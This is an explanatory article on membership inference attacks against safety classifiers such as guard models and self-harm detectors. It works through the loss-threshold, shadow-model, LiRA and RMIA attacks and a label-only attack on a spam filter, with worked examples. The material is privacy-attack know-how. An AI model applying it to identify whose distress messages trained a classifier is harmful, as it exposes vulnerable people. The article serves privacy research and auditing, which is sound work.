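# Membership inference attacks on safety classifiers

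## Safety classifiers and the membership question

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels text or conversations as safe or unsafe, or as showing a user at risk. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and one meant to recognise despair or abuse needs examples from real and often vulnerable people. This creates a privacy problem, because an outsider who can query the classifier may be able to work out whether a particular conversation was among its training examples.

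A membership inference attack is a statistical test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training set. Researchers have run these attacks on other kinds of model since the late 2010s. In the first systematic study of such attacks on safety classifiers, *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that they had trained for the purpose.

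### From text to verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's guard model. Guard models are safety classifiers that developers build from a language model and use to screen another model's inputs or outputs. In one example from the paper, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the chatbot answers that the user should go to the zoo and steal one. The guard receives this exchange inside an instruction that lists the forbidden categories and tells it to assess either the user or the chatbot. The correct output is "safe" for the user's question and "unsafe", followed by the code for criminal planning, for the chatbot's reply.

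Behind the one-word output there is a number. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Llama Guard's score comes from the probability of its first token. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's paper on its own guard models, which answer "Yes" or "No" to the question whether a text breaks a rule, gives the conversion as a formula. With its two adjustable constants at the values that Google used for its benchmark tests, the formula comes down to:

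probability of violation = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72 and "No" a probability of 0.08, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens. The score is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9. An operator will block the text with a threshold of 0.8 but allow it with a threshold of 0.95. *PGuard* (2026) describes a recent guard from Alibaba that has a separate threshold for each category of risk. PGuard computes its probabilities while the chatbot is still writing, so an application can interrupt a reply partway through.

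Other safety classifiers are meant to detect users in trouble. Anthropic runs a small model over active conversations on Claude.ai to detect talk of suicide and self-harm. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes a two-stage version in Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A first model flags messages liberally, a slower language model checks them, and if the risk is confirmed, the user sees a banner with crisis resources. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a system in which trained staff review automated detections of possible self-harm and may then have a message sent to a friend or relative the user has nominated.

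The input to a classifier may be a single prompt, a dialogue of many turns, or several conversations by one user. Longer inputs let the classifier detect risks that a single message hides. A person trying to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules can spread the request over exchanges that each look harmless, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary until they are read alongside signs of distress in an earlier chat. Longer inputs also make membership more revealing. When the input spans several conversations, an attacker learns about a pattern in someone's life over time, as Hughes and colleagues note, rather than about one message.

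### The membership game

Researchers define the attack as a game, a convention borrowed from cryptography. A referee starts with a labeled message, such as one that begins "I've been feeling really down lately" and is labeled "unsafe", and flips a fair coin. The referee adds the message to the training set if the coin lands heads and leaves it out if it lands tails, then trains the classifier as usual. The attacker receives the message, its label and access to the trained classifier, and has to say whether the message was in the training set.

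*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes two "worlds", one with the example in training and one without. Its formal definition follows an earlier one in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017), in which a coin flip decides whether the attacker gets an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker's task is much the same under both descriptions.

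Because of the coin flip, an attacker who never queries the classifier will be right half the time, so any success beyond that must come from the model. Yeom and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as twice the probability of a right guess, minus one, so an attacker who is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 0.2. Members and non-members come from a common source for the same reason. If all the members dated from 2024 and all the non-members from 2026, an attacker could win by noticing topical references, and we would learn nothing about the classifier.

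In a membership inference attack, the attacker already holds the text, so the attack by itself does not let anyone read a stranger's conversation. In an extraction attack, the attacker starts without the text and tries to recover it from the model. In attribute inference, the attacker holds part of a record and uses the model to fill in the rest, for instance a patient's genotype from an otherwise known medical file. Yeom and colleagues proved that success at attribute inference implies some success at membership inference, but did not prove the converse. Carlini and colleagues add that extraction attacks rely on membership tests to help separate real training text from plausible text the model invented.

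Membership inference can still do harm. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine a model that predicts how cancer patients respond to a drug. An attacker who learns that someone is in the training set learns that the person has cancer, because the set contains only cancer patients. The model's output alone would not reveal this. Similarly, if every positive example in a safety classifier's training set comes from a person in distress, an attacker who identifies someone's conversation as a positive example learns that the person was in distress.

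The training sets of safety classifiers also contain ordinary conversations, so membership is informative only together with the label. The attacker in the study by Hughes and colleagues therefore tests a text and a label as a pair. Someone who holds a despairing message usually knows of the despair from reading it. The attack also reveals that a company collected the message, kept it and trained on it under a particular label. Hughes and colleagues write that membership of a prompt reveals that a specific user submitted it, but this is true only if the attacker can already tie the words to that user. *SoK* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the games used to define such attacks, distinguishes the membership of a record from the membership of a person, who may have contributed many records.

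### Why training leaves a trace

Training adjusts a model to give a higher probability to the correct label of each training example. This improves its predictions on other texts only to the extent that they resemble the training examples. The model therefore tends to be more accurate and more confident on its training data than on other texts. When the difference is large, the model has overfitted.

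Even a crude attacker can use this by guessing "member" whenever the classifier gets the label right. If a classifier is right on 98% of its training texts and 88% of new ones, that rule wins the game 55% of the time. Yeom and colleagues showed that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, but is not necessary. They altered a training procedure so that the resulting model generalised almost as well as before, but its outputs revealed exactly which examples were members. That case is contrived. More commonly, a model that does well on average leaks because it has memorised a few of its examples.

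Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave this idea a precise form. The memorisation of an example is

Pr[a model trained with the example gives its label] − Pr[a model trained without it gives its label]

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training. If 95% of training runs that include a message label it correctly, and only 30% of runs that leave it out do so, the score is 0.65. Feldman suggests treating anything above some fixed value, such as 0.5, as memorised. The average of this score over the training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy, so a small gap is compatible with heavy memorisation of a small number of examples.

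Feldman argues that even a good training method often cannot avoid this without losing accuracy. If the data is a mixture of a few common kinds of message and a long tail of rare ones, a training set of *n* messages will contain many kinds that appear exactly once. Some of these kinds make up around 1/*n* of all messages, so similar messages will turn up later, and fitting the lone example improves accuracy. Other kinds are so rare that nothing like the example will appear again, and fitting it is useless. One example is not enough to tell these cases apart. But the kinds with frequency near 1/*n* add up to a substantial share of the data, so the accurate policy is to fit all the lone examples, even though the people behind the useless ones lose privacy with no gain in accuracy.

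Feldman works through a standard long-tailed case with 50,000 training examples drawn from 50,000 kinds, whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error, which would be about 15% in a ten-class problem.

Safety data plausibly has a long tail of rare examples. Meta's red team labelled 13,997 prompts for Llama Guard, of which 89 fell under suicide and self-harm. Any particular way of hinting at self-harm may have occurred once among those 89 or not at all.

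Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on image datasets and found that removing memorised examples from training lowered accuracy significantly. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a model with new combinations of their features. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, calls it unclear whether the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets. The theory may also apply less well to guard models, because it requires that the learner be unable to predict a lone example's label from anything else. A guard starts from a language model with a great deal of general knowledge, which may supply the label for many rare messages.

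General knowledge helps less when the label itself is in dispute. Safety data contains many texts on which annotators disagree, and Hughes and colleagues build their attack on boundary examples, where an independently trained classifier gives the true label a low probability. If the classifier under attack is still confident of that label, the most likely reason is memorisation. This inference goes somewhat beyond Feldman's argument, which concerns rare examples. An ambiguous message may have hundreds of close neighbours in the training set, and on Feldman's account, memorising an odd label is then unnecessary and can even hurt performance. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether ambiguous messages leak their membership in the training set.

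### Measuring an attack

Most attacks score each candidate text, and the attacker declares every candidate that scores above some threshold a member. The table shows one such threshold for 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, using the headline rates that Hughes and colleagues report for their distress classifier.

| | Accused | Not accused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 190 | 810 | 1,000 |
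| Non-members | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly flags, here 190 of 1,000, or 19%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly flags, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so researchers fix the false-positive rate and report the true-positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged candidates that are members, here 190 of 240, or 79%. A false-positive rate of 5% is easily mistaken for a precision of 95%, and Hughes and colleagues make this mistake in passing when they explain the measure as 5% of flagged candidates being false alarms. Precision also falls when members are rare among the candidates.

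Attack AUC summarizes an attack's performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect attack yields 1.

Carlini and colleagues argue that averages of this kind are the wrong measure, and illustrate this with two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but among 100,000 people the first identifies 100 with certainty, while the second gives the attacker no good reason to accuse anyone. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and consider false-positive rates between 3% and 40% too high to mean much in practice. The table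 uses a 5% false-positive rate, which is within that range, so the 19% should not be read as the share of people an attacker could name with confidence.

### What the attacker sees

An attacker with score access sees the classifier's probabilities, while one with label-only access sees only the final verdict. Salem and colleagues give some spam filters as an example of label-only access, because the user sees only which folder a message lands in. Ash's crisis banner is similar, since the classifier alone controls whether it appears.

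The difference between seeing scores and seeing only verdicts matters because training on a message often changes a classifier's confidence without changing its verdict. A classifier may give the correct verdict with a probability of 0.97 if it trained on the message and 0.81 if it did not, and only an attacker who sees the scores can observe this difference directly. But hiding the scores does not make a classifier safe from membership inference. Choquette-Choo and colleagues recover much of the missing information by sending altered copies of an input and observing how much alteration it takes to flip the verdict, though this requires many more queries. Their method also works on services that return scores, since the verdict can always be derived from the score.

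Developers who publish a model's weights (the numbers set by training) give up control over what an attacker sees. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) determines the verdicts of two safety classifiers with published weights, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, by comparing the models' internal scores for the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens. Anyone who downloads the weights can do the same, even if the classifier outputs only a single word.

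## The loss, shadow-model and likelihood-ratio attacks

An attacker with score access can see the probability that the target classifier gives to a message's correct label, but this probability is hard to interpret. A value of 0.99 may mean that the classifier was trained on the message, or only that the message is easy to classify. Most later work builds on three attacks, which differ mainly in how they handle this ambiguity and in how many extra models the attacker has to train.

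### Thresholding the loss

Training a classifier means reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on an example. For most classifiers the loss is

loss = −log p

where p is the probability of the correct label and the logarithm is natural. A p of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a p of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a p of 0.1 gives 2.30. Training lowers the loss on members most, so a low loss is some evidence of membership.

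Yeom and colleagues proposed the simplest score-based attack. The attacker sends the message to the classifier once, computes the loss from the returned probability and the known label, and guesses "member" if the loss is below a threshold. In their experiments on image classifiers, they set the threshold to the classifier's average loss on its training set, which developers often publish. They also analysed a variant in which the attacker guesses "non-member" with a probability proportional to the loss. This attacker's advantage equals the gap between the average loss on new examples and on training examples, divided by the largest possible loss. If the loss can only be 0 or 1, the attacker guesses "member" exactly when the classifier is right.

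Yeom and colleagues tested the threshold on three standard image collections, with equal numbers of members and non-members. Precision was 50.5% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 69.4% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 87.4% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes). The attack identified more than 99% of the members in each collection, but its precision on CIFAR-10 implies that it also misclassified about 44% of the non-members as members.

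Carlini and colleagues later tested the loss attack when the attacker labels only the most suspicious candidates as members. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92% test accuracy, the attack was right 60% of the time overall. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, which is slightly worse than guessing at random. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member. A high loss is therefore good evidence that the classifier did not train on an example, but an attacker who wants to expose someone needs evidence that it did, and a low loss is poor evidence of that.

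The loss attack remains the usual baseline because it takes very little computation. In *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers*, Novak and Abusaqer (2026) ran it against two sentiment classifiers, which label sentences from the standard SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. One was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weights for words and word pairs. The other was DistilBERT, a compact language model that they fine-tuned, or trained further on this task. The attack AUC was 0.56 on the logistic regression and 0.58 on DistilBERT, while random guessing would give 0.5.

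Novak and Abusaqer then tried one mitigation on each model. For the logistic regression, they strengthened the regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. This lowered the AUC from 0.56 to 0.54 and the accuracy from 87.6% to 85.7%. For DistilBERT, they stopped training early, after two passes over the data instead of three. This lowered the AUC from 0.580 to 0.565, removing less than a fifth of the attack's margin over guessing, and the accuracy barely moved, from 94.66% to 94.65%.

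Even these modest AUCs may overstate the leak. The members came from SST-2's training split and the non-members from its validation split, and the two splits are not equally difficult. Novak and Abusaqer also held back a fifth of the training split. DistilBERT's average loss was 0.05 on its members, 0.23 on the held-back sentences and 0.45 on the validation sentences. So more than half of the gap between members and non-members is a difference between the held-back and validation sentences, and DistilBERT trained on neither. For the logistic regression the share is nearly three quarters. Average losses do not translate directly into an AUC, but a test with the held-back sentences as non-members would probably have produced a lower one.

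### Learning from shadow models

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) published a more elaborate attack in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, a year before Yeom and colleagues. Their attacker trains a second classifier to recognise members of the training set, rather than choosing a threshold by hand.

In the shadow-model attack, the attacker gathers labelled data that resembles the target's training data and trains several shadow models on different samples of it, using the same method or commercial service that produced the target. The attacker then queries each shadow model with its own training examples and an equal number of other examples, and marks each output "in" or "out". The attacker uses these marked outputs to train an attack model, which takes a list of class probabilities and predicts whether the example that produced them was a member. Each class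 has its own attack model because a classifier's outputs differ from class to class. Finally, the attacker queries the target with the candidate and passes the output to the attack model for the candidate's class.

Shokri and colleagues tested this on images, shopping histories, location check-ins, census records and hospital stays, with between 10 and 100 shadow models depending on the dataset. In their best-known experiment, they uploaded shopping records to Google's and Amazon's machine-learning services, which trained models to sort customers into 100 purchase styles. With 20 shadow models, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's. On Texas hospital records, where the model predicted a patient's main procedure, the attack's precision was above 70% for half of the procedures.

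An attacker can sometimes train shadow models without real data. Shokri and colleagues also started from random shopping records and altered them step by step, keeping each change that raised the target's confidence in a chosen class. Each synthetic record took about 156 queries, and using these records instead of real ones lowered the attack's precision only from 93.5% to 89.6%. The researchers doubted that the search would work for high-resolution images because there are too many possible images to explore, and long conversations pose the same problem.

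Shokri and colleagues found that their attack was much less precise against models with two classes, and many safety classifiers have exactly two labels. When the Google model sorted shoppers into two styles instead of 100, the attack's precision dropped from 93.5% to 50.5%, and on a two-class income-prediction task it was 50.3%. Shokri and colleagues suggest that a two-class model gives the attacker too little information, because its two probabilities add up to one and so amount to a single number. But the two-style model also hardly overfitted. Its accuracy was 99.9% on training data and 98.4% on new data, compared with 99.9% and 65.9% for the 100-style model. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether precision dropped because there were fewer classes or because there was less overfitting, and a safety classifier with two labels may still overfit badly on its contested examples.

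The idea of shadow models has remained more useful than the original shadow-model attack. When Carlini and colleagues re-ran the attack on CIFAR-10 with 256 shadow models, it found 0.3% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The loss attack found none at that rate, and both attacks were right a little under 60% of the time on average. The shadow-model attack is weak because its attack model learns one rule for each class. It treats a plain threat and an ambiguous joke alike if both are labeled "unsafe", although the target's confidence means something different in each case.

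### Allowing for difficulty

Suppose an attacker has two candidate messages: a request for a soup recipe, labelled "safe", and "lol I'm so done with everything", labelled "unsafe". The attacker also has a reference model (another name for a shadow model) and knows that neither message was in that model's training data.

| | Target's p | Reference's p | Target's loss | log(target's p) − log(reference's p) |
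|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe request | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| "So done" message | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.81 |

The loss attack ranks the recipe request as the likelier member because its loss is lower. But the reference model is almost as confident about the recipe without having trained on it, so the target's confidence is little evidence of membership. For the "so done" message, the target gives the label a probability of 0.90, while the reference model is much less confident. Something in the target's training set must account for that difference, and the message itself is an obvious candidate. Subtracting the reference model's score therefore ranks the "so done" message as the likelier member.

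Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, call this difficulty calibration. They compute any membership score on the target, average the same score over one or more reference models, and take the difference. Most of their experiments used a single reference model. Calibration raised the AUC of the loss attack from 0.54 to 0.65 on a small credit dataset and from 0.68 to 0.73 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, where the target overfitted so heavily that the plain loss attack already reached 0.91, calibration did not improve it. Attackers who hold the target's weights can also use a shortcut that Watson and colleagues describe, in which they continue training the target on other data until it starts to forget its original examples, then use the result as the reference. This was usually somewhat less effective than training a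 reference from scratch.

Their tests covered images and tables, but calibration probably matters for text too, because messages vary widely in difficulty. Many contain a word or phrase that settles the label for any competent classifier, and stock phrases recur so often that a classifier will be confident about a new message containing them. Such messages get low losses whether or not they are members. Messages that rely on irony, slang or hints get high losses, and a classifier that has memorised one may still give it a higher loss than it gives a recipe request.

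Carlini and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, a language model, on half of a set of one million sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. The loss attack was right 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing, because a sentence's loss depended far more on how predictable its wording was than on whether the model had trained on it. Watson and colleagues' calibrated attack was right 65.4% of the time. Safety classifiers predict labels rather than words, so the difference between the two attacks may not be the same size for them.

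Subtraction can also mislead, because models trained on different samples can disagree widely on a hard message even when none of them trained on it. If the target gives an unseen message a probability of 0.50 and the one reference model gives it 0.20, the difference in logarithms is 0.92, which is higher than for the "so done" message. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) reports that calibration separates members from easy non-members very well but considerably raises the scores of some non-members with medium or high loss. To tell whether a difference is evidence of membership, the attacker has to know how much the models' confidence on that message normally varies.

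### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures this variation. It treats the two cases of the membership game, a model trained with the message and a model trained without it, as hypotheses. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at any fixed false-positive rate compares how likely the observation is under each hypothesis and classifies the message as a member when the ratio is high enough. Nobody can compute the likelihood of an entire neural network, so LiRA uses a single number instead, the target's confidence in the correct label.

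The attack needs a description of how that number varies, and the bell-shaped normal (Gaussian) distribution is the convenient choice, since a mean and a variance specify it completely. Probabilities do not follow a bell curve, because they bunch up against 0 and 1. Carlini and colleagues therefore apply the logit transform

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

which stretches both ends of the scale. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.9 into 2.2, 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9. On CIFAR-10 the transformed values were close to normal, while the raw probabilities and the losses were not. The full attack then runs as follows.

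1. Train many shadow models on random samples of suitable data, half of them with the message in the training set and half without.
2. Query every shadow model with the message and convert its p to φ(p).
3. Compute the mean and variance of these values for the "with" models, and separately for the "without" models.
4. Query the target, convert its p in the same way, and compute

Λ = N(φ(p); μ_with, σ²_with) / N(φ(p); μ_without, σ²_without)

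where N(φ; μ, σ²) is the height at φ of a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². The attacker guesses "member" if Λ exceeds a threshold.

In the "so done" example, the target probability is 0.90, so φ(p) = log 9 = 2.20. Suppose the shadow models trained with the message average 2.0 on this scale, those trained without it average −0.5, and both variances are 1. The target's value is 0.2 from the "with" mean, which gives a curve height of 0.391, and 2.7 from the "without" mean, which gives a height of 0.0105. The ratio is about 37, so this confidence is about 37 times as likely from a model trained with the message as from one trained without it.

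A likelihood ratio of 37 means 37-to-1 odds that the message is a member, or a 97% probability, only if members and non-members are equally common among the candidates. If one candidate in a thousand is a member, the same ratio raises the probability from 0.1% to about 3.6%, so calling the message a member would be wrong about 96% of the time.

The procedure above is called the online version because the attacker has to train new models after learning which message to test. In the offline version, the attacker trains only "without" models, in advance, and estimates how often a model that had not trained on the message would be at least this confident. In the example, 2.20 is 2.7 standard deviations above the "without" mean, and a normal variable is that far above its mean about 0.35% of the time. The attacker would therefore conclude that the message was in the training data if they tolerated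 a false-positive rate of 1%, but not if they tolerated only 0.1%.

Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, WikiText-103 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They trained 64 shadow models for ImageNet and 256 for each of the others. An attacker can use the same shadow models to test every candidate if each candidate is in the training sets of half the models. The table gives the share of members that each attack identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

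| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Shadow models with an attack model | 0.3% | 1.6% | not applicable |
| Loss minus reference average | 1.3% | 5.4% | 1.1% |
| LiRA (online) | 8.4% | 27.6% | 1.4% |

LiRA's improvement over the loss attack is large at low false-positive rates but small on average. On CIFAR-10, LiRA was right 63.8% of the time and the loss attack 59.4%. Carlini and colleagues added LiRA's components one by one and measured the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. On CIFAR-10, giving each image its own threshold raised it from 0.0% to 1.7%, and the logit transform and normal curves raised it to 5.6%. The rest of the gain came from querying the target with flipped and shifted copies of each image, which works because the target had trained on such copies. A text classifier trained only on original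 messages has no such copies to exploit, so 5.6% is the fairer figure for it. On WikiText-103, almost all of the gain came from calibration rather than from LiRA's more careful statistics.

LiRA also shows that a classifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its privacy. Carlini and colleagues found pairs of CIFAR-10 models with identical gaps between training and test accuracy, one of which was 100 times as vulnerable as the other. Vulnerability varies just as much between individual examples. When they added 1,000 images with random, mostly wrong labels to a training set of 50,000, the "with" and "without" curves were much further apart for those images than for ordinary ones. Only a model that trained on a photograph of a dog labelled "truck" will assign high confidence to that label, and the same is true of a message with a disputed safety label.

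Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that for a given degree of overconfidence, the attack becomes harder as the labels become less predictable, because the model spreads its probability more evenly across the labels for members and non-members alike. This does not establish that ambiguous messages are the safest, because the argument holds overconfidence fixed, and a classifier that has memorised a disputed label is overconfident about that message.

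Zhu and colleagues also distinguish attackers who see every class probability from those who see only the probability of the correct label, which is generally less useful. A safe/unsafe classifier has only two labels, so either probability determines the other and the distinction disappears. Shokri and colleagues thought this single output was too little for their own attack, but it is all LiRA needs. LiRA can still detect that a message was in the training data only if training on it changed that probability.

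### Fewer reference models

LiRA is still the standard benchmark for new attacks, as *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) notes, although *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) finds it considerably weaker outside favourable laboratory conditions. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Carlini and colleagues took six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model, so training 256 of them takes about a day. Fine-tuning 256 guard models, each with billions of weights, would take much more computation.

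LiRA performs worse with few shadow models because it cannot estimate each example's variance well from them. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack deteriorates quickly below 64 models, and that it then works better to estimate a single variance for all examples and a separate mean for each. The offline version saves the most work because it can reuse the same models for any later candidate. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, it found at most 20% fewer members than the online version at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023) did not match this result in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*. They ran the published code on CIFAR-10 with 127 "without" models and got an AUC of 0.55, against 0.72 for the online version with twice as many models.

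Zarifzadeh and colleagues propose RMIA (robust membership inference attack), which uses extra data to compensate for having fewer reference models. The attacker divides the target's p for the candidate by the average p of the reference models, then does the same for many other texts from the same population that the target did not train on. The membership score is the share of those texts whose ratios are lower than the candidate's by a chosen margin. The "so done" message has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.40, or 2.25. If 970 of 1,000 other messages have a lower ratio, its score with no margin is 0.97. The attacker uses the other messages to estimate how large a ratio can get by chance, while LiRA requires dozens of additional models for this. The offline form of RMIA uses only "without" models and scales up their average to allow for the "with" models that the attacker did not train.

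With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.69 and offline LiRA reached 0.53. With 254 models, the online versions both reached 0.72, though RMIA still found somewhat more members at very low false-positive rates. Training the shadow models to imitate the target's outputs can also reduce computation, because each model then resembles the target more closely. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) notes that such methods have improved on LiRA for images, but that training still accounts for most of the computation. Hughes and colleagues go furthest in reducing computation in their study of safety classifiers. The score they call LiRA uses one reference model and no normal curves, which makes it the calibrated loss of Watson and colleagues.

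Most of these comparisons use models trained from scratch, whereas developers usually make guard models by fine-tuning. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) compared the attacks on fine-tuned image classifiers and, unlike Zarifzadeh and colleagues, found that LiRA was the strongest in most settings. LiRA's performance levelled off at about 64 shadow models, while RMIA was steadier with few models but never overtook it. These results give an attacker who can do only a few fine-tuning runs a reason to choose RMIA, and a developer auditing a classifier before release a reason to use LiRA.

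Bai and colleagues also found that LiRA and most other attacks weaken as the number of training examples per class grows. They tested only datasets with classes of equal size, but Shokri and colleagues had found that within a single model, classes with more training data generally leaked less. If this holds for text, a safety classifier most exposes the people whose messages fall into its smallest categories, such as suicide and self-harm in Llama Guard's training data.

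## A spam filter attacked through its labels alone

LiRA and similar attacks need the target classifier's scores, which an attacker with label-only access does not have. In *Membership Inference on Word Embedding and Beyond*, Mahloujifar, Inan and colleagues (2021) attacked a filter that returned only "spam" or "not spam". They tried to find out whether a particular person's emails had been used to build it.

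### How emails move words

The filter consisted of a word embedding and a linear classifier. A word embedding assigns each word a list of numbers, called a vector. Mahloujifar and colleagues made the embedding with Word2Vec, an algorithm that learns from which words occur near each other and gives words with related meanings similar vectors. The vector for "dog", for example, ends up closer to the one for "cat" than to the one for "cake". The linear classifier multiplies the numbers representing a message by fixed weights, adds up the results and labels the message spam if the total is high enough.

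Training the embedding on a person's emails changes how close together it places certain words. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of "remote" and "work", which appear together far more often in emails from late 2020 than in earlier ones, so an embedding trained on those emails will place the two words closer together. The attacker looks for pairs of ordinary words that move closer together when the embedding is trained on the target's emails, but not when it is trained on other people's.

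To find them, the attacker needs the person's emails and a set of shadow embeddings, half of them trained with those emails and half without. For each pair of adjacent words in the emails, the attacker measures the distance between the two words' vectors in every shadow embedding. The attacker uses distances rather than the vectors themselves because two equally good embeddings can be rotated copies of each other, which changes the vectors but not the distances. The attacker then runs a lasso regression, which fits a weighted sum of the distances and pushes most of the weights to zero. This leaves a few pairs whose distances best separate the embeddings trained with the emails from those trained without them.

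An attacker who could look up vectors directly would need little more than this. In tests on 10,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, the direct attack was correct about 90% of the time when it had enough of the person's text, and it had some success with a single email. It also worked when the shadow embeddings were trained on emails from a different company, Avocado, provided there were enough of them.

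### Flipping the verdict

Users of a spam filter cannot look up its vectors, so the attacker measures them indirectly. The attacker appends copies of one of the chosen words to a probe message and counts how many it takes to change the verdict. Two words with similar vectors shift a linear classifier's total in the same direction by similar amounts, so they should change the verdict after a similar number of copies.

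Suppose the filter labels a message spam when its total is above zero. A probe message has a total of −1.0 and each "remote" adds 0.30, so the fourth copy changes the label to spam. If the filter did not train on the person's emails, each "work" adds only 0.15, and five copies are not enough. If it did, training has moved "work" closer to "remote", so each copy adds 0.28 and the fourth again changes the label to spam.

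One flip is weak evidence, since a word's effect also depends on everything else in the training data. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore took 100 probe messages and appended each chosen word to each message up to five times. With 20 chosen words, this would take 10,100 queries, including the 100 unaltered probes. They trained 500 shadow embeddings and 500 shadow classifiers and sent the same probes to each classifier. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise which lists of verdicts came from filters built with the person's emails. Finally, they queried the target filter and gave its verdicts to the forest.

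The table shows how often the forest was right. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Sentences from the target person | Emails trained only the embedding | Emails trained the embedding and the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 77% |
| 100 | 69% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 91% |

In the middle column, emails from 30 Avocado users trained the embedding, and Enron emails trained the spam classifier. No one had labelled the target person's emails for the classifier, yet its verdicts still revealed that those emails had been used to train the embedding. The same result on a safety classifier would show that a company had used someone's messages to build one component, but not that anyone had labelled those messages as signs of distress. In the last column, the same data trained both parts. Mahloujifar and colleagues expected the attack to do better here because this version involves less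 randomness.

These accuracies are for an even mix of members and non-members. If one candidate in 100 contributed to the filter, and the attack classifies 79% of each group correctly, fewer than 4% of the people it flags will be contributors. Mahloujifar and colleagues do not give the classifier attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, so it is unclear whether an attacker could confidently identify a few contributors.

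The filter was also much simpler than a modern guard model. Word2Vec gives a word the same vector wherever it appears, and a linear classifier responds predictably to each extra copy. A guard model computes a new representation of each word from its context, so a fifth "work" may have quite a different effect from the first. Mahloujifar and colleagues left transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to future work. They did attack an older kind of text generator, which learns its own word vectors, using only its top prediction for the next word. The attack was correct for 71% of users, so word pairs can reveal membership without Word2Vec.

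### One message or a whole mailbox

The spam-filter attack tests whether the filter was trained on a person's collection of texts. In Mahloujifar and colleagues' game, the referee trains on either the target person's dataset or someone else's, and the attacker holds the target's whole dataset. A correct answer does not single out any one email, so in Salem and colleagues' terms, the attack is closer to testing the membership of a person than of a record.

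A real operator might train on only some of each person's emails. Mahloujifar and colleagues tested this case on the embedding alone. Their attacker likewise trained the shadow embeddings on random portions of the emails, so the regression chose a more varied set of word pairs, and the attack could still succeed.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against NLP Classification Models* (Shejwalkar, Inan and colleagues, 2021) compared user-level inference with inference about single texts, using both transformer and older recurrent text classifiers. User-level inference was significantly stronger. The data included Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and according to Novak and Abusaqer, vulnerability depended partly on how much data each user had contributed. Novak and Abusaqer's own single-sentence attack did little better than guessing, even with access to scores.

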